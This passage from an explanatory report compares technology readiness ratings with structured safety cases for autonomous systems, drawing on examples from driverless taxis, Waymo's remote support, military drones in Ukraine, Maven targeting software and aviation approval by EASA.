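Swaminathan and colleagues' scheme improves on a bare number because each level comes with an argument that outsiders could challenge. But none of its three headings is devoted to whether passengers or safety drivers understand the vehicle. Drivers' over-reliance on Tesla's Autopilot shows why that understanding matters. The scheme is a proposal that no regulator seems to have adopted.

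### Building a safety case

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one district, by day and in dry weather, at up to 50 kilometres an hour. Its main claim is that the taxis are safe enough to operate under these conditions. Several narrower claims support it, each with its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi detects pedestrians in time to stop | Track tests, and results from the district's own streets | Few recorded cases of children stepping out between parked cars |
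| It recognises when it has left its permitted conditions | Tests with artificial rain and closed roads | Sudden local showers |
| It can stop safely when it can't continue | Trials with deliberately disabled sensors | Streets with nowhere to pull over |
| Remote staff can help a stranded taxi | Exercises that measure response times | A network failure that strands fifty taxis at once |

A readiness assessor might assign TRL 8 on the same evidence. That rating would be easier to quote, but it would hide the shortage of cases involving children. Unlike the rating, the table would also show which claims needed new evidence, starting with pedestrian detection, if the company later wanted to operate at night.

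The company usually writes its own safety case and chooses the evidence, so it may not look very hard for anything that weakens the argument. A long safety case can also persuade a tired reviewer by its length alone. Independent reviewers help, as they do in readiness assessments, but they need enough expertise and access to find what the company left out.

Several standards describe what such an argument should contain. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers autonomous products and is best known for its use with self-driving vehicles. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, which gives guidance on building the argument for a learned component. The aviation standard draws on both, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, so the two industries' methods overlap more than they appear to. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, specifically covers AI in road vehicles.

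Developers use arguments partly because road tests alone can rarely prove enough. A driver-assistance engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. By the zero-failure calculation, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or about 82 years for a thousand cars driving ten hours a day. The team therefore has to combine road tests with analysis, simulation and evidence about individual parts.

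Waymo's driverless taxis are a practical example of a restricted claim. The company's expansion since its early service in Phoenix has still depended on place and conditions. Steckler (2026) notes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that the cars operate only on validated roads, have trouble with some weather and unexpected obstacles, and can get help from remote staff in the United States and the Philippines.

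Waymo's remote staff help make its service work, so its record is evidence about the cars and staff together. A company that copied the driving software but not the support centre couldn't rely on that record. A good safety case would document this dependence, but a readiness level for "driverless taxis" probably wouldn't reflect it.

### When an enemy chooses the conditions

Developers can program an automated car not to drive in snow. Armed forces have less choice about where they operate their systems, and an opponent will look for conditions in which those systems fail. This makes it much harder to define an operational design domain for a weapon than for a car.

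Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, gives examples from the war in Ukraine. Both sides jam the radio links and satellite navigation that remotely piloted drones depend on. Greater autonomy would help, because a drone that finds its own way has no link to jam, but some units have instead connected drones to their pilots by fibre-optic cable. Others have reduced the resolution of the images their drones transmit, to make them harder for the enemy to detect. Image-recognition software that receives these images would have to work with worse pictures than it may have been trained on.

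A drone's small computer causes another gap between testing and use. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that fit on such computers perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions. An assessor who rated the laboratory version would overestimate how well the drone detects objects. EASA's implementation step, which compares the trained model with the one that flies, addresses a similar problem.

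The US Department of Defense uses readiness levels more formally than the aviation agencies do. Its technology readiness assessments inform the decision on whether to continue funding a major programme into full development. A separate judgement is needed later on whether a particular unit can safely use the finished system on a particular mission.

A general readiness assessment treats a learned component much like any other critical technology, so it can miss the gaps in training data and human preparation that Browne's framework is meant to catch.

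Testing also competes with pressure to move fast. The White House wants the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI, and the Pentagon has called for an "AI-first" force. Steckler agrees that military bureaucracy is often far too slow, and notes that the Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. But Steckler would modernise testing and oversight rather than remove them, and would invest in better test environments and in red teams, groups that play the enemy and try to make a system fail. In Steckler's view, poor testing could endanger soldiers and make them less willing to use the technology, which would eventually slow adoption.

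Steckler expects trust to determine how widely soldiers use a system, so their acceptance matters a great deal in practice. It is much less clear that their acceptance formally counts when the department buys a system.

Wide use of a system doesn't show that it deserves trust. Steckler cites an official's figures for Maven, the military's targeting software. Image recognition increased its output from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and adding a language model raised this to 5,000. The figures are evidence of heavy use, but they don't measure how often the software is wrong or whether anyone checking 5,000 targets a day has time to notice its errors.

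### A rating and a permission

No regulator appears to accept a readiness level as grounds for approving an autonomous system. EASA and the FAA require evidence that a design meets specific requirements, and a high rating from its developer would not exempt the design from any of them. The defence assessments come closest to giving a rating official force, but they inform decisions about development and purchasing rather than approval.

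This is probably as it should be, because a rating such as TRL 7 summarises how far a technology has come, while an approval rests on a claim about one use, such as "This network is safe enough to recommend altitudes to a pilot who can ignore it." Somebody can test, dispute or withdraw that claim. If Collins wanted its network to change the aircraft's altitude directly, the network would be just as mature, but the original argument would no longer apply because it depended on the pilot deciding whether to follow the recommendation.

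Bosch and colleagues reached a related conclusion about organisations that use generative AI to develop software. Two of them had previously published a five-level maturity model. After interviewing eighteen senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence, the team came to think that a single scale left out more than it captured. Their new model has eight dimensions, and a higher level isn't necessarily better. An organisation's checks need to be adequate for the authority it gives the AI, so a level of human oversight that is sensible for one company could be reckless for another.

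Eighteen interviews can't establish that this is right, and Bosch and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis for others to test. The hypothesis does fit how aviation regulators work. EASA asks for more evidence as a system gains authority or its failures become more serious. It doesn't expect every product to advance towards level 3, and an altitude adviser can be successful while staying at level 1 for its whole life.

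The work behind a readiness rating can still be useful to a regulator. Suppose a team has taken the docking network to capability level 8 and trust level 7. The ratings alone would add little to a safety case, but the records behind them might be strong evidence. Stress test results could support a claim that the network copes with a failed thruster. Notes from operators who had watched it in orbit could support a claim that they know when to intervene, especially if the team had also tested that knowledge.
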